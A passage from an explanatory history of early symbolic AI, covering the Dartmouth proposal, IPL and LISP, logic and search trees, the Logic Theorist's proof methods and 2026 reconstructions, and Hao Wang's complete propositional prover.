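# Symbolic AI in the 1950s and 1960s: how it worked, what it did well and where it failed

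## Symbols, rules and search trees

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the attempt to produce intelligent behaviour by storing knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulating them with written rules. Such a program keeps statements such as "p implies q" in memory, compares them, takes them apart and builds new ones. It searches for a proof, a plan or a chess move by trying sequences of these steps. Many of the best-known AI programs from about 1955 to 1970 worked this way. The term "symbolic AI" came later, as did "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", which the philosopher John Haugeland coined in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*.

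### Where the work began

The first group consisted of Allen Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, and Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They started with chess. Moews and Shrager (2026) recount in *Executable Archaeology* that the three decided in October 1955 to try geometry, but soon moved on to symbolic logic because a geometry program, unlike a logic program, would have had to cope with diagrams and visual perception. The resulting program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of logical theorems.

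McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky was at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester at IBM and Claude Shannon at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from their proposal, and the Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the meeting, according to Dartmouth (2026). They based the study on the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They also speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, though they admitted that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely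 or worked out examples. They thought the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs, more than of computing power.

Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist to the workshop in the summer of 1956. According to Moews and Shrager, its developers had specified it completely and simulated it by hand, with Simon's family and students playing the parts of the machine, but it was not yet fully running on any computer. It produced its first machine proof that August, though later accounts often describe what Newell and Simon brought to the workshop as a working program.

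Two more centres followed, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. McCarthy and Minsky started an Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT in the autumn of 1958 without writing a proposal. McCarthy (1979) recalled in *History of Lisp* that they asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and that the director of the laboratory supporting the project asked them to supervise some of its six mathematics graduate students as well. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962.

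Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to explain how humans think. They offered the Logic Theorist as a model of human problem solving, watched people work on logic problems, and revised the program based on what they saw. Arthur Samuel at IBM, by contrast, wanted a program that played checkers, as Shrager (2026) points out in *Executable Archaeology*, a separate paper under the same main title. These aims call for different ways of judging results. A program that solves a problem by working through a million cases fails as an imitation of human thought, even if its answer is correct, but the method is fine if the aim is only to get the answer and the machine has enough time and memory.

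Symbol manipulation was not the only approach. The Dartmouth proposal had a heading for "neuron nets", networks of simple artificial nerve cells that might arrange themselves to form concepts, and it named half a dozen people or groups already working on them. Two of the four proposers were among them. Minsky had written a doctoral thesis on neural nets, and Rochester had simulated them on computers. Such a machine, like the perceptrons (trainable pattern recognisers) of a few years later, stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not in sentences that a person could read.

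### What a symbol is to a computer

Everything in a computer's memory is a pattern of bits, and computers in the 1950s usually treated those patterns as numbers. A symbol is a pattern that the program uses only as a name. McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, required only that the machine could tell different "atomic symbols" apart. The letters in a symbol such as APPLE were only for the programmer's convenience. To test whether two symbols were the same, the program checked whether both referred to the same location in memory.

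An expression is a structure that a programmer builds out of symbols. Take the formula "q implies (p or q)", which is one of the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. As a list, with the connective in front, it reads:

(IMPLIES Q (OR P Q))

In memory this becomes a chain of cells. Each cell has two halves. The first half holds an item of the list, and the second half holds the address of the next cell. Where an item is itself a list, the first half holds the address at which that inner list begins. With invented addresses:

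| Cell | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | IMPLIES | 101 |
| 101 | Q | 102 |
| 102 | 103 | end |
| 103 | OR | 104 |
| 104 | P | 105 |
| 105 | Q | end |

To determine what kind of formula this is, a program reads the first half of cell 100. McCarthy explained that he put the connective first because a program usually has to find the main connective before it can determine its next step.

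Suppose a rule allows the program to replace "x implies y" by "(not x) or y". To apply it here, the program has to build (OR (NOT Q) (OR P Q)). It takes four unused cells, two for the new outer list and two for (NOT Q), and then links the new outer list to cell 102, where the old tail begins. The old and new expressions now share the inner formula (OR P Q), so the program doesn't need to copy it. The operation is the same whatever P and Q stand for.

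McCarthy gave three reasons in 1960 for storing expressions as linked lists. First, nobody can predict how many expressions a program will create or how long they will get, so fixed-size blocks of storage fit badly. Second, a single freed cell can be reused at once, whereas odd-sized gaps between blocks are hard to fill. Third, a part that occurs in several expressions needs storing only once. The drawback is slower access, because the machine can calculate where the hundredth entry in a table of numbers is but has to follow ninety-nine links to reach it in a list.

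### IPL and LISP

Existing programming languages were little help with any of this, so Newell, Shaw and Simon made their own, the Information Processing Language (IPL), which went through five versions. The first was a notation for an imaginary machine. IPL-II ran on RAND's own computer, the JOHNNIAC, and stored each pair of addresses in one machine word, much as in the table above. IPL-III used too much memory and its makers soon dropped it. IPL-V first ran in early 1958 and was the only one the group formally released to the public. *An Introduction to Information Processing Language V* (Newell and Tonge, 1960) lists versions of it for three models of IBM computer.

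IPL was powerful but unpleasant to use. A programmer wrote it one small instruction at a time, as in machine code, and had to return every discarded cell to the pool of free ones by hand. McCarthy heard about IPL-II at Dartmouth and felt, he wrote later, "little temptation to copy" it. He liked the way FORTRAN, IBM's new language for scientific calculation, let people write formulas more or less as formulas. At IBM, Gelernter, Hansen and Gerberich added list functions to FORTRAN for a program that proved theorems in geometry, and described the work in *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*. But FORTRAN did not allow a routine to call itself, which is the natural way to process nested expressions, since the parts of a formula are formulas too.

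McCarthy met this problem in the summer of 1958, when he chose the differentiation of algebraic expressions as an exercise. The rules are short. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a product, differentiate one factor at a time, leave the others alone, and add up the results. Each rule calls for further derivatives, so the routine must apply itself to smaller and smaller pieces until it reaches single symbols. For x(x + a)y, differentiated with respect to x, McCarthy's 1960 definition gives a list that reads, in ordinary notation,

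1 × (x + a) × y + x × (1 + 0) × y + x × (x + a) × 0

which is correct and which no student would leave in that state. The last product is zero and "one plus zero" is one, but simplifying takes further rules, and nobody had put any in.

The language that grew out of this was LISP, short for "list processor". The Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* archive holds the MIT project's first memo on it, from September 1958. Programming began that autumn, and McCarthy published the full description in April 1960. LISP let functions call themselves, and it also reclaimed memory automatically. When the program ran out of free memory cells, the system marked every cell the program could still reach and returned the rest to the pool. McCarthy's group called this garbage collection. On the IBM 704 it took several seconds for a pool of about 15,000 cells. Shrager, who spent months writing a modern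 interpreter for IPL-V, concluded that IPL already had essentially everything LISP had except garbage collection and a readable notation. Those two features evidently mattered a good deal, since LISP is still in use and IPL had almost died out by the early 1970s.

### Logic as a notation and as a set of rules

A program that reasons with expressions needs a notation with exact meanings and rules for deriving one expression from another, and logic already had both.

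Propositional logic deals with whole statements, which it combines using "not", "and", "or" and "implies". Let p be "the switch is on" and q be "the lamp is lit". Then "p implies q" is false only when the switch is on and the lamp is not lit, and true in the other three cases. Propositional logic does not represent the structure within p or q.

A rule of inference licenses a new statement on the strength of statements already accepted. The best-known one is detachment, or *modus ponens*: from "p" and "p implies q", conclude "q". If the switch is on, and the switch being on implies that the lamp is lit, the lamp is lit. Another rule allows substitution, so that any expression may take the place of a letter in an axiom if it does so at every occurrence of that letter. Here is a complete proof that uses substitution and a definition:

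1. (a or a) implies a. This is an axiom of *Principia*.
2. ((not p) or (not p)) implies (not p). Substitute "not p" for "a".
3. (p implies (not p)) implies (not p). By definition, "x implies y" is the same as "(not x) or y", so the left-hand side can change its form.

In words, a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. Each step only matches one pattern of symbols against another and rewrites it, which a program can do.

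First-order logic opens the statements up. It speaks of objects, their properties and the relations between them, and it adds the phrases "for all" and "there exists". McCarthy's own example of such a formula as a list was (ALL (X) (OR (P X) (Q X Y))), or "for every x, either x has property P or x stands in relation Q to y". Something more homely would be

(ALL (X Y) (IMPLIES (NORTH X Y) (SOUTH Y X)))

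If the program also holds (NORTH BOSTON NEWYORK), it can substitute BOSTON for X and NEWYORK for Y, apply detachment, and derive (SOUTH NEWYORK BOSTON). One general sentence covers every pair of cities, whereas propositional logic would need a separate statement for each pair. The words are still only labels, so the derivation would still work if G17 replaced NORTH throughout.

### Search trees

Rules of inference determine which steps are allowed but not which one to take, and there are usually several. The standard way to represent these choices is a search tree. The root is the starting point, such as a theorem to prove or a chess position. Each legal step is a branch to a new state, from which further steps branch out. Solving the problem means finding a path from the root to a state that passes some test of success.

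How big is the tree? If every state allows b steps (the branching factor) and the program looks d steps ahead (the depth), there are b states after one step, b × b after two, and

b^d

at depth d. With b = 10 and d = 6 that makes 10^6, or a million. Counting the levels above as well gives 1,111,111 states in all, so nearly all of the tree is in its bottom layer. A machine that examined a thousand states a second would get through them in under twenty minutes. For d = 12 the bottom layer has a million million states, and the same machine would need about 32 years. This growth is the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware does surprisingly little against it, since a machine ten times as fast gets just one level deeper in the same time. Cutting the number of branches does a lot more. With five steps to choose from at each point, the six-level tree has 15,625 states at the bottom, a sixty-fourth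 of the original number.

Real search trees are less regular than the formula implies, because the number of options varies from state to state and different paths often lead to the same state, which a program with enough memory can detect and exploit. But the formula still shows the basic difficulty, which researchers recognized early. The Dartmouth proposal called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. It observed that one could then try all possible answers in order, but dismissed this as inefficient. Search was still attractive because, as Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a programmer can have the machine search through a large space of attempts even when nobody knows exactly how to solve the problem. The programmer then needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for avoiding most of that space, such as "try first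 the steps that make the formula look more like the goal". A heuristic often shortens the search, but it may also steer the program away from the only solution.

### A store of knowledge and a procedure

Most programs of this period had two parts. One was a store of explicit knowledge, such as axioms, facts or the rules of a game, and the other was a procedure that matched and rewrote expressions in the store and decided what to try next. McCarthy planned a similar division in the late 1950s. He wanted to represent information about the world as sentences in a formal language and have a separate reasoning program decide what to do by drawing inferences from them. Newell and Simon later made the much stronger claim, which they called the physical symbol system hypothesis, that manipulating symbols is all that intelligence requires.

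Because of this split, one can give such a program new information by adding a sentence, without changing the procedure. Anyone who can read the notation can check the program's sentences and delete any that are wrong. The reasoning also leaves a record. When Shrager ran a 1963 version of the Logic Theorist, it found the three-line proof above, printed the axiom it had started from and named the two methods it had used.

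Reading the 1963 code more than sixty years later, Moews and Shrager found a faulty rule. From "q C r" and "r implies s", the program inferred "q C s", where C could be any connective. This is sound if C is "or", but not if C is "if and only if". In that case, when q and r are false and s is true, both premises hold but the conclusion fails. A reader can find such a mistake in the code and fix it by changing that one rule, but no comparable inspection is possible when the knowledge consists of connection strengths.

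This benefit extends only to what is in the store, however. The original 1956 Logic Theorist applied the definition of "implies" within the routine that compared two formulas, so its use never appeared as a step in the proof. The 1963 version made such replacements visible by treating them as explicit methods. Long traces were also hard to check. When Shrager's reconstruction first ran without crashing, it produced thousands of lines of trace, any of which might have been correct, and still failed to prove simple theorems. Because the program was supposed to explore and turn back, backtracking caused by a bug looked much like proper backtracking. Telling them apart meant keeping track of both the machine's workings and the strategy of the proof.

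## How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

The Logic Theorist takes a formula and searches for a proof of it. Newell and Simon (1956) described the design in *The Logic Theory Machine* and contrasted its heuristic methods, modelled on human problem solving, with the systematic algorithms usual in computing. Most of the program's well-known results come from the later version that ran on the JOHNNIAC. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) explained the program to psychologists in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*.

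### Five axioms and four methods

The program starts with the five axioms that *Principia* gives for propositional logic:

| Number | Axiom |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | (A or A) implies A |
| 1.3 | B implies (A or B) |
| 1.4 | (A or B) implies (B or A) |
| 1.5 | (A or (B or C)) implies (B or (A or C)) |
| 1.6 | (B implies C) implies ((A or B) implies (A or C)) |

The program can substitute expressions for the capital letters here, but it must leave the small letters p, q and r unchanged because they belong to the goal. It can also use the definition that lets it exchange "x implies y" for "(not x) or y", and a list of theorems from earlier in the book. It cannot test whether the goal is true, so if the goal is false, it searches until it runs out of time, memory or things to try.

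A program could reason forward from the axioms, deriving one theorem after another until the goal turned up. The Logic Theorist works backward from the goal, using four methods:

- Substitution looks for a known theorem that becomes the goal when expressions fill its letters.
- Detachment looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the goal. It is then enough to prove A.
- Forward chaining applies to a goal of the form "a implies c". If "a implies b" is a known theorem, it is enough to prove "b implies c".
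- Backward chaining applies to the same kind of goal. If "b implies c" is a known theorem, it is enough to prove "a implies b".

Only substitution can finish a proof. The other methods replace the goal with a subproblem, a new expression that may be easier to prove.

Newell and colleagues used the goal "p implies p" as their example. The program first tries substitution and finds no suitable theorem. It then tries detachment, which needs a theorem that ends in "p implies p". With "not p" for A and p for B, axiom 1.3 becomes "p implies ((not p) or p)", which by the definition of "implies" is "p implies (p implies p)". The subproblem is now to prove p on its own, but p cannot be proved because it could be any statement. Later the program tries forward chaining. It already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so it needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is axiom 1.2 with p for A.

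Each subproblem is a formula to prove, like the original goal, so the program can apply all four methods to it and get further subproblems. It keeps these on a list, and an executive routine decides which to try next and can put simple ones first. The program doesn't retry a subproblem it has already failed to solve. The search tree grows as the program runs, and its shape depends on which known theorems fit the subproblems.

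### Finding a theorem that fits

All four methods rely on a matching process that tries to make two expressions identical. Suppose the program is trying to prove theorem 2.02, "q implies (p implies q)", by matching it with axiom 1.3, "B implies (A or B)". The main connectives agree, so the program compares the left-hand sides and replaces B with q. It then compares the right-hand sides, "p implies q" and "A or q". Their connectives differ, so it uses the definition of "implies" to rewrite "p implies q" as "(not p) or q", and then replaces A with "not p". The two expressions are now identical, which proves the theorem.

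Matching starts from the goal, so the goal determines what to substitute. A cruder program would replace the letters in axiom 1.3 with one expression after another and compare each result with the goal. Because expressions can be any length, there are infinitely many substitutions to try.

To avoid matching the goal against every theorem in memory, the program first applies a similarity test. It describes each expression by counting its levels of nesting, its distinct variables and its places for variables. For example, it treats "p implies (p or p)" and "q implies (q implies q)" as alike because each has one variable, with one place on the left and two on the right. It attempts substitution only with theorems that resemble the goal, which in practice meant about ten per cent of those in memory. It uses a different test to pick theorems for detachment. The similarity test is a heuristic because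 it can discard a theorem that would have worked. Substitution can change an expression's description. "A implies A" has one variable and two places, but replacing A with "p or q" gives it two variables and four places.

### Theorem 2.45

Theorem 2.45 is "not (p or q) implies not p". In words, if neither of two statements is true, then the first is not true.

Substitution fails because no axiom or earlier theorem has the right form. The program then tries detachment and looks for a theorem whose right-hand side it can match with the goal, "not (p or q) implies not p". Theorem 2.16, "(A implies B) implies (not B implies not A)", matches when A is replaced with p and B with "p or q". Its left-hand side then becomes "p implies (p or q)", which is the new subproblem. Substitution solves it at once, because it is an instance of theorem 2.2, "A implies (A or B)".

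The finished proof runs in the opposite direction from the search:

1. A implies (A or B). This is theorem 2.2.
2. p implies (p or q). Substitute p for A and q for B.
3. (A implies B) implies (not B implies not A). This is theorem 2.16.
4. (p implies (p or q)) implies (not (p or q) implies not p). Substitute p for A and "p or q" for B.
5. not (p or q) implies not p. Detach the right-hand side of line 4, using line 2.

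The program took 12 minutes to find this proof. Matching the two theorems it used can account for only a small part of that time. The program spent the rest on theorems that did not fit and subproblems that did not lead to a proof. The printed proof leaves out these failed attempts.

### Thirty-eight theorems out of 52

Newell, Shaw and Simon published their main experiment in *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957). They gave the program the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia*, in the book's order, and it proved 38. It proved 17 of these by substitution alone. Another 19 took two steps, a detachment or chaining followed by a substitution, and only 2 took three. The program proved theorem 2.01 from axiom 1.2 in 10 seconds. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and most of the others took one to five minutes, though a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

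One of the failures was theorem 2.31, "(p or (q or r)) implies ((p or q) or r)", on which the program gave up after 23 minutes. The theorem only moves a pair of brackets, but the program had no built-in rule that the grouping of "or" makes no difference, so it had to derive the result from the axioms. A short proof exists. Theorem 2.3 leads from "p or (q or r)" to "p or (r or q)", axiom 1.5 leads from there to "r or (p or q)", and axiom 1.4 swaps the two halves. By the program's way of counting, this proof has three steps (two chainings and a substitution). The program's longest proofs for any of the 52 theorems also had three steps, and it found only two of that length.

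The program's success depended heavily on which theorems it already had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved 2.12, "p implies not not p", in about ten seconds. The proof takes a single substitution. Theorem 2.11 is "A or not A", and putting "not p" for A gives "(not p) or (not not p)", which is 2.12 by the definition of "implies". When Newell and colleagues removed everything except the axioms, the program found no proof. They then restored one theorem, 2.03, "(A implies not B) implies (B implies not A)", and it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. One such proof uses 2.03 for a detachment, which leaves "not p implies not p" to prove. The program can prove that by chaining two axioms, as it did for "p implies p".

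Newell, Shaw and Simon regarded the effect of problem order on the program as evidence that it resembled a human solver, since people also do better with a hint or when problems come in a helpful order. This evidence is fairly weak, because any problem solver that can build on stored results will depend on their order. They acknowledged that they had designed the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to data from people, and that they could so far compare it with human solvers only in general terms. Their better argument was that the program worked, which showed that simple, fully specified processes were enough to find proofs. Psychologists had until then described such processes only vaguely.

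The program's most celebrated proof, of theorem 2.85, is shorter than the one in *Principia*. The theorem comes after the first 52, so the proof is not among the 38. Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him, according to an account that Moews and Shrager quote. The team wrote up the proof in January 1958 in a working paper that lists "L. T." as the first author.

### The British Museum algorithm

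In their 1957 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon called a process an algorithm for a problem only if it was certain to find a solution eventually, provided one existed. They called a process a heuristic if it might solve the problem but was not guaranteed to. Computer scientists today use "algorithm" for any exactly specified procedure, which would include the Logic Theorist itself.

For comparison, Newell, Shaw and Simon described an exhaustive procedure called the British Museum algorithm. The name alludes to the idea that monkeys typing at random for long enough would reproduce all the books in the museum. The procedure begins with the axioms, each of which counts as a one-step proof of itself. It then makes every permitted substitution, replacement and detachment to get all the proofs that are one step longer, removes duplicates, and checks whether the goal has appeared. If not, it repeats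 these steps with the larger collection.

This procedure is an algorithm in their sense, because it eventually generates every provable formula, but it is extremely slow. Detachment needs two expressions, so a collection of a thousand expressions gives a million ordered pairs, and a collection of ten thousand gives a hundred million. The procedure uses the goal only in the final check, so it does the same work in the same order whatever it is supposed to prove. Newell and colleagues estimated that it would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

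The comparison shows that the program's success owed little to raw speed. It does not show that a guaranteed result must take centuries, because the British Museum algorithm is a particularly wasteful exhaustive procedure. Logicians could already decide whether a propositional formula is valid by working out its truth value in every case, and theorem 2.45 has two variables and therefore only four cases. This method does not give a proof from the axioms of *Principia*, which was the task Newell, Shaw and Simon had set. But the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that was both complete and much faster than theirs.

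### Where the effort went

The time needed for a proof rose roughly exponentially with its length, as one would expect of a branching search. Newell, Shaw and Simon also found what they called a plateau. Most of the proofs came early, and beyond a certain amount of effort further computing produced few new ones. Exponential growth makes this plausible, because once the program has found nearly all the two-step proofs within its reach, it has to do several times as much work before it starts to find three-step proofs. Doubling the running time or the machine's speed would have added few proofs to the 38 it found.

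The JOHNNIAC was slow, carrying out about 15,000 operations a second. It had 4,096 words of fast memory and another 9,216 on magnetic drums. The program also used much of the machine's time on bookkeeping. Proving theorem 2.48 took 51,450 operations of its list-processing language and about 45 minutes. That is about nineteen list operations a second, so each one required several hundred machine instructions.

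The Logic Theorist needed 51,450 operations to prove theorem 2.48, "not (p or q) implies (p or not q)", when it had all the earlier theorems available. It needed only 18,558, or about 15 minutes, when it had just the axioms and theorem 2.16. The longer list makes a shorter proof possible because it contains theorem 2.46, "not (p or q) implies not q", which leads to the goal in one chaining step with axiom 1.3. Without 2.46, the program has to derive that theorem too, from 2.16. But the longer list held up to 41 formulas, against six on the short one, and each extra formula was another candidate for every method at every subproblem. Newell and colleagues attributed the extra work to the many blind alleys that the program explored.

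An additional theorem could speed up the search or slow it down. One of the earlier theorems was a single substitution away from 2.12, and the program found it before it had to branch out. No earlier theorem was that close to 2.48, so every irrelevant formula in the list added work. A mathematician who knows more theorems doesn't usually get slower, presumably because he has a good idea of where to look, but the Logic Theorist had only its similarity test to guide it.

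In the 1957 measurements, that test saved little or no time. It reduced the number of attempted matches, but comparing descriptions also takes time, and a failed match is usually quick because two unsuitable expressions often differ within the first few symbols. The test would have taken even longer if the program had computed each description afresh. Instead, the program described the axioms once at the start, which took about twenty seconds and saved about a third of the computing time later on. That figure measures the benefit of storing the descriptions rather than the benefit of the test itself.

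One variant of the program recorded which theorems had proved useful with each method and tried those first. This was a form of learning, as was storing a theorem for later use. The program could not invent new methods or improve the descriptions it used to judge similarity, and its designers listed both among the kinds of human learning it lacked.

### Running the old programs in 2026

Nobody had ever run the 1956 version on a machine, as far as anyone knows, until Moews did so in 2026. He transcribed the published listing, wrote an interpreter for its language and gave it the same 52 theorems. He also ran a version from 1963. Stefferud (1963) had published that one as a teaching aid, also under the title *The Logic Theory Machine*, after simplifying the parts that were hard to explain and adding a new way to rewrite sub-expressions. Moews and Shrager compared the results with those of 1957:

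| Version | Theorems proved, of 52 | Limits on the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, simulated by hand at the time | 40 | 50 attempts at substitution |
| 1957, on the JOHNNIAC | 38 | time and memory, amounts apparently not stated |
| 1963, for teaching | 33, plus 2 doubtful | 50 attempts at substitution, 50 subproblems, 200,000 interpreter steps |

The original design therefore did about as well as its authors' famous figure suggests. The difference between 40 and 38 means little, because the limits were different and Moews had to repair the 1956 program before it would run. In May 1956, Newell and Simon had expected from their hand simulations that the program would prove the theorems of the chapter, which was too optimistic, at least within these limits. Of its twelve failures, three involve reversing an implication, as in "(p implies q) implies (not q implies not p)", and six involve rearranging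 formulas built with "or", including 2.31, which none of the three versions could prove.

In the new runs, the programs could use every preceding theorem, whether or not they had proved it. Moews and Shrager took this rule from the 1957 paper, although in 1958 Newell and colleagues described the program as storing theorems once it had proved them. The rule let the 1963 version prove theorem 2.55 by combining 2.25 with 2.53, both of which it had failed to prove. A score of 38 or 40 therefore counts the theorems that a program could prove when given all the earlier ones in the book, which is much easier than deriving each one from the axioms.

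Some of the gaps in the 1956 program exist because it was a specification that people executed by hand. For example, it can report that a proof exists but has no instructions for printing the steps, which a person simulating the program would already have on paper. Moews added instructions to print each step and wrote a separate program to put the steps in order. The JOHNNIAC version did print its proofs, on a long strip of paper. The 1956 listing has about 300 instructions, compared with about 3,000 lines for the 1963 version, which can assemble and print proofs and also has to manage its own memory.

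A more serious fault was that the 1956 program sometimes tried to replace a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. If it replaces p with "not p", the result still contains p, so it makes the replacement again and never stops. Moews solved this by treating all variables in subproblems as fixed.

Matching becomes harder when both expressions contain letters whose values are still open. Suppose the goal is theorem 2.2, "p implies (p or q)". By axiom 1.3, "p implies (c or p)" holds for any c, so chaining leaves the subproblem "(c or p) implies (p or q)". This is an instance of axiom 1.4 only if c is q. A correct procedure has to discover this and then keep c as q throughout the proof. The 1963 version accepted the subproblem as an instance of axiom 1.4 with c still open, which is why Moews and Shrager count its proof of 2.2 as doubtful. Handling such matches correctly requires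 unification, a method that became standard in theorem proving only after 1965.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained in 1957 that the Logic Theorist could not prove theorem 2.13, "p or not not not p". The 1963 version proves it using the faulty chaining rule, which ignores the connective. It applies the rule to "p or not p" and "not p implies not not not p". The inference happens to be sound in this case because the connective is "or".

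A proof that Shrager published a few months earlier is unsound. It came from his first reconstruction of the 1963 program, which he gave 23 theorems, some from later chapters of *Principia*, with a tighter limit of 20,000 interpreter steps. The program proved 16. Shrager singled out theorem 4.25, "p if and only if (p or p)", as a striking example of how the program built on its earlier results. The printed proof starts from "p if and only if p" and "p implies (p or p)" and reaches the theorem by forward chaining, but it never shows that "p or p" implies p. The theorem is true, but the same reasoning, with "p implies (p or q)" as the second premise, would also prove "p if and only if (p or q)", which is false whenever p is false and q is true.

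## Complete proof procedures and resolution

The logician Hao Wang spent the summer of 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, writing programs that proved theorems of *Principia* by a method quite unlike the Logic Theorist's. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes three of them. The first handles propositional logic. It always stops, and it either prints a proof or shows that the formula is not a theorem. It uses no axioms, stored theorems or heuristics.

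### Wang's method

The program works on sequents. A sequent consists of two lists of formulas with an arrow between them. It holds if at least one formula on the left is false or at least one on the right is true, so testing "A implies B" means testing A → B. The program finds the leftmost connective in the sequent and removes it by a rule that depends on the connective and on its side of the arrow. There are ten of these rules, two for each of five connectives. Four are enough for the examples below:

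- "Not A" on the left: remove it and put A on the right.
- "Not A" on the right: remove it and put A on the left.
- "A or B" on the right: replace it with the two formulas A, B.
- "A or B" on the left: make two sequents, one with A in its place and one with B. Both must hold.

The program repeats this until only letters remain. If a letter appears on both sides of the arrow, the sequent holds whether that letter is true or false. If no letter does, making every letter on the left true and every letter on the right false gives a counterexample.

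Theorem 2.45, "not (P or Q) implies not P", takes three steps:

1. not (P or Q) → not P. This is the theorem, with an arrow for its main "implies".
2. → not P, P or Q. The first "not" has gone, and "P or Q" has moved to the right.
3. P → P or Q. The other "not" has gone, and P has moved to the left.
4. P → P, Q. The "or" has gone. P stands on both sides, so the theorem holds.

Theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist failed to prove, needs the splitting rule. Its left-hand side, "P or (Q or R)", splits into P and "Q or R", which splits again into Q and R. The three branches end in P → P, Q, R; Q → P, Q, R; and R → P, Q, R, all of which hold. With an invalid formula such as "(P or Q) implies P", one branch ends in Q → P, which fails and gives the counterexample in which Q is true and P is false.

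Each step of Wang's procedure removes a connective, so the process must end, and every formula it produces is part of the original one. Detachment, the rule that infers q from p and "p implies q", sets no such limit, because p can be arbitrarily long and complicated. Wang took the idea of avoiding detachment from the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen.

His program proved over 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. Reading punched cards and printing took twelve thirteenths of that time, so the proving took less than 3 minutes. The theorems included all 52 that Newell, Shaw and Simon had used, which together took less than half a minute of computing. Including printing, theorem 2.45 took about 3 seconds and theorem 2.31 about 6.

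The method can still produce very long proofs. One of Wang's test formulas has 13 occurrences of "if and only if", each of which splits the sequent in two, so a complete proof has 2^14 − 1, or 16,383, lines. Wang estimated that the machine would need about five hours to print them all. Without printing, it took just under half an hour to get the answer. A truth table for the same formula has only eight rows, because the formula contains only three different letters. Memory was not a problem, because the program follows one branch at a time and never has more than 13 lines waiting.

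Another of Wang's programs tried to pick out interesting theorems instead of proving given ones. It formed and tested about 14,000 formulas an hour and saved about 1,000 theorems. Its tests for triviality were so crude that it produced too much output for him to handle, and he did not attempt to analyse it.

### The argument over heuristics

Wang wrote that "there is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife," and added that Newell, Shaw and Simon had still not managed to kill the chicken. He particularly objected that they had argued for heuristics by comparing them with the wasteful British Museum algorithm. He also distrusted the word "heuristic", because it suggests the art of discovery but often means only that a method may fail. He thought "strategy" would be a better name.

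Martin Davis, who had written theorem-proving programs himself in those years, criticized both sides in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001). He thought Wang had not quite understood that the designers of the Logic Theorist wanted a program that looks for a proof roughly as a person might, rather than an efficient generator of proofs. But he thought the designers had invited Wang's criticism by writing as if the British Museum algorithm were the only alternative. Davis noted that the logician Emil Post had in effect shown in 1921 how to turn a truth table into a proof from the axioms of *Principia*. So even by the designers' own standard of proof, they could have used a simple method that was guaranteed to work.

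Wang's program also ran on a faster machine, an IBM 704 rather than the JOHNNIAC, and the Logic Theorist spent much of its running time on bookkeeping. These differences explain part of the gap in speed, which was nearly 3,000 to 1 for theorem 2.45, excluding Wang's printing time. They hardly explain why Wang's program proved all 52 theorems and the Logic Theorist only 38. The Logic Theorist had to guess what to try at every subproblem, which Wang's method never requires.

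Wang was right about how to get proofs in propositional logic. His results are not evidence about how people find proofs, and he acknowledged that the comparison could be called unfair because the approaches differed so much. He thought researchers should put off studying partial strategies until they reached a field with no efficient general algorithm, and first-order logic was one of his two examples.

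### No procedure decides first-order logic

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Turing's proof depends on the fact that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could use it to write a program that takes the text of any program, predicts whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Given its own text, this new program would do the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

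*The Mechanization of Mathematics* (Beeson, 2003) explains why no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from a set of first-order axioms. Such axioms can describe how a computing machine works, and the statement "machine M stops on input x" follows from them exactly when M does stop on x. A procedure that could always determine what follows from the axioms could therefore predict which machines stop, and no procedure can do that.

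Complete proof procedures are still possible. Such a procedure finds a proof of every valid formula, given enough time and memory, but it runs forever on some formulas that are not valid. While it is running, the user cannot tell whether it will eventually find a proof or never stop.

Some parts of first-order logic have decision procedures. Wang's remaining program dealt with one such part, and it proved about 85 per cent of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia* in about an hour. By November 1959 he had an improved version that proved all 158 in about four minutes. One print-out showed a proof of theorem 13.3 without the first-order reasoning that Whitehead and Russell had used. Wang suspected a mistake in his program, but he checked and found that propositional logic was enough.

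He was surprised that every one of these theorems belonged to the decidable part. Davis pointed out that the achievement depended on this, so it was little evidence of what could be done with harder first-order problems. A decision procedure can also be impractical. In 1954 Davis had programmed one for statements about adding whole numbers, on a computer in Princeton, and its best result was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Researchers later showed that the procedure's running time grows faster than exponentially.

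### Gilmore's program and the Davis-Putnam rules

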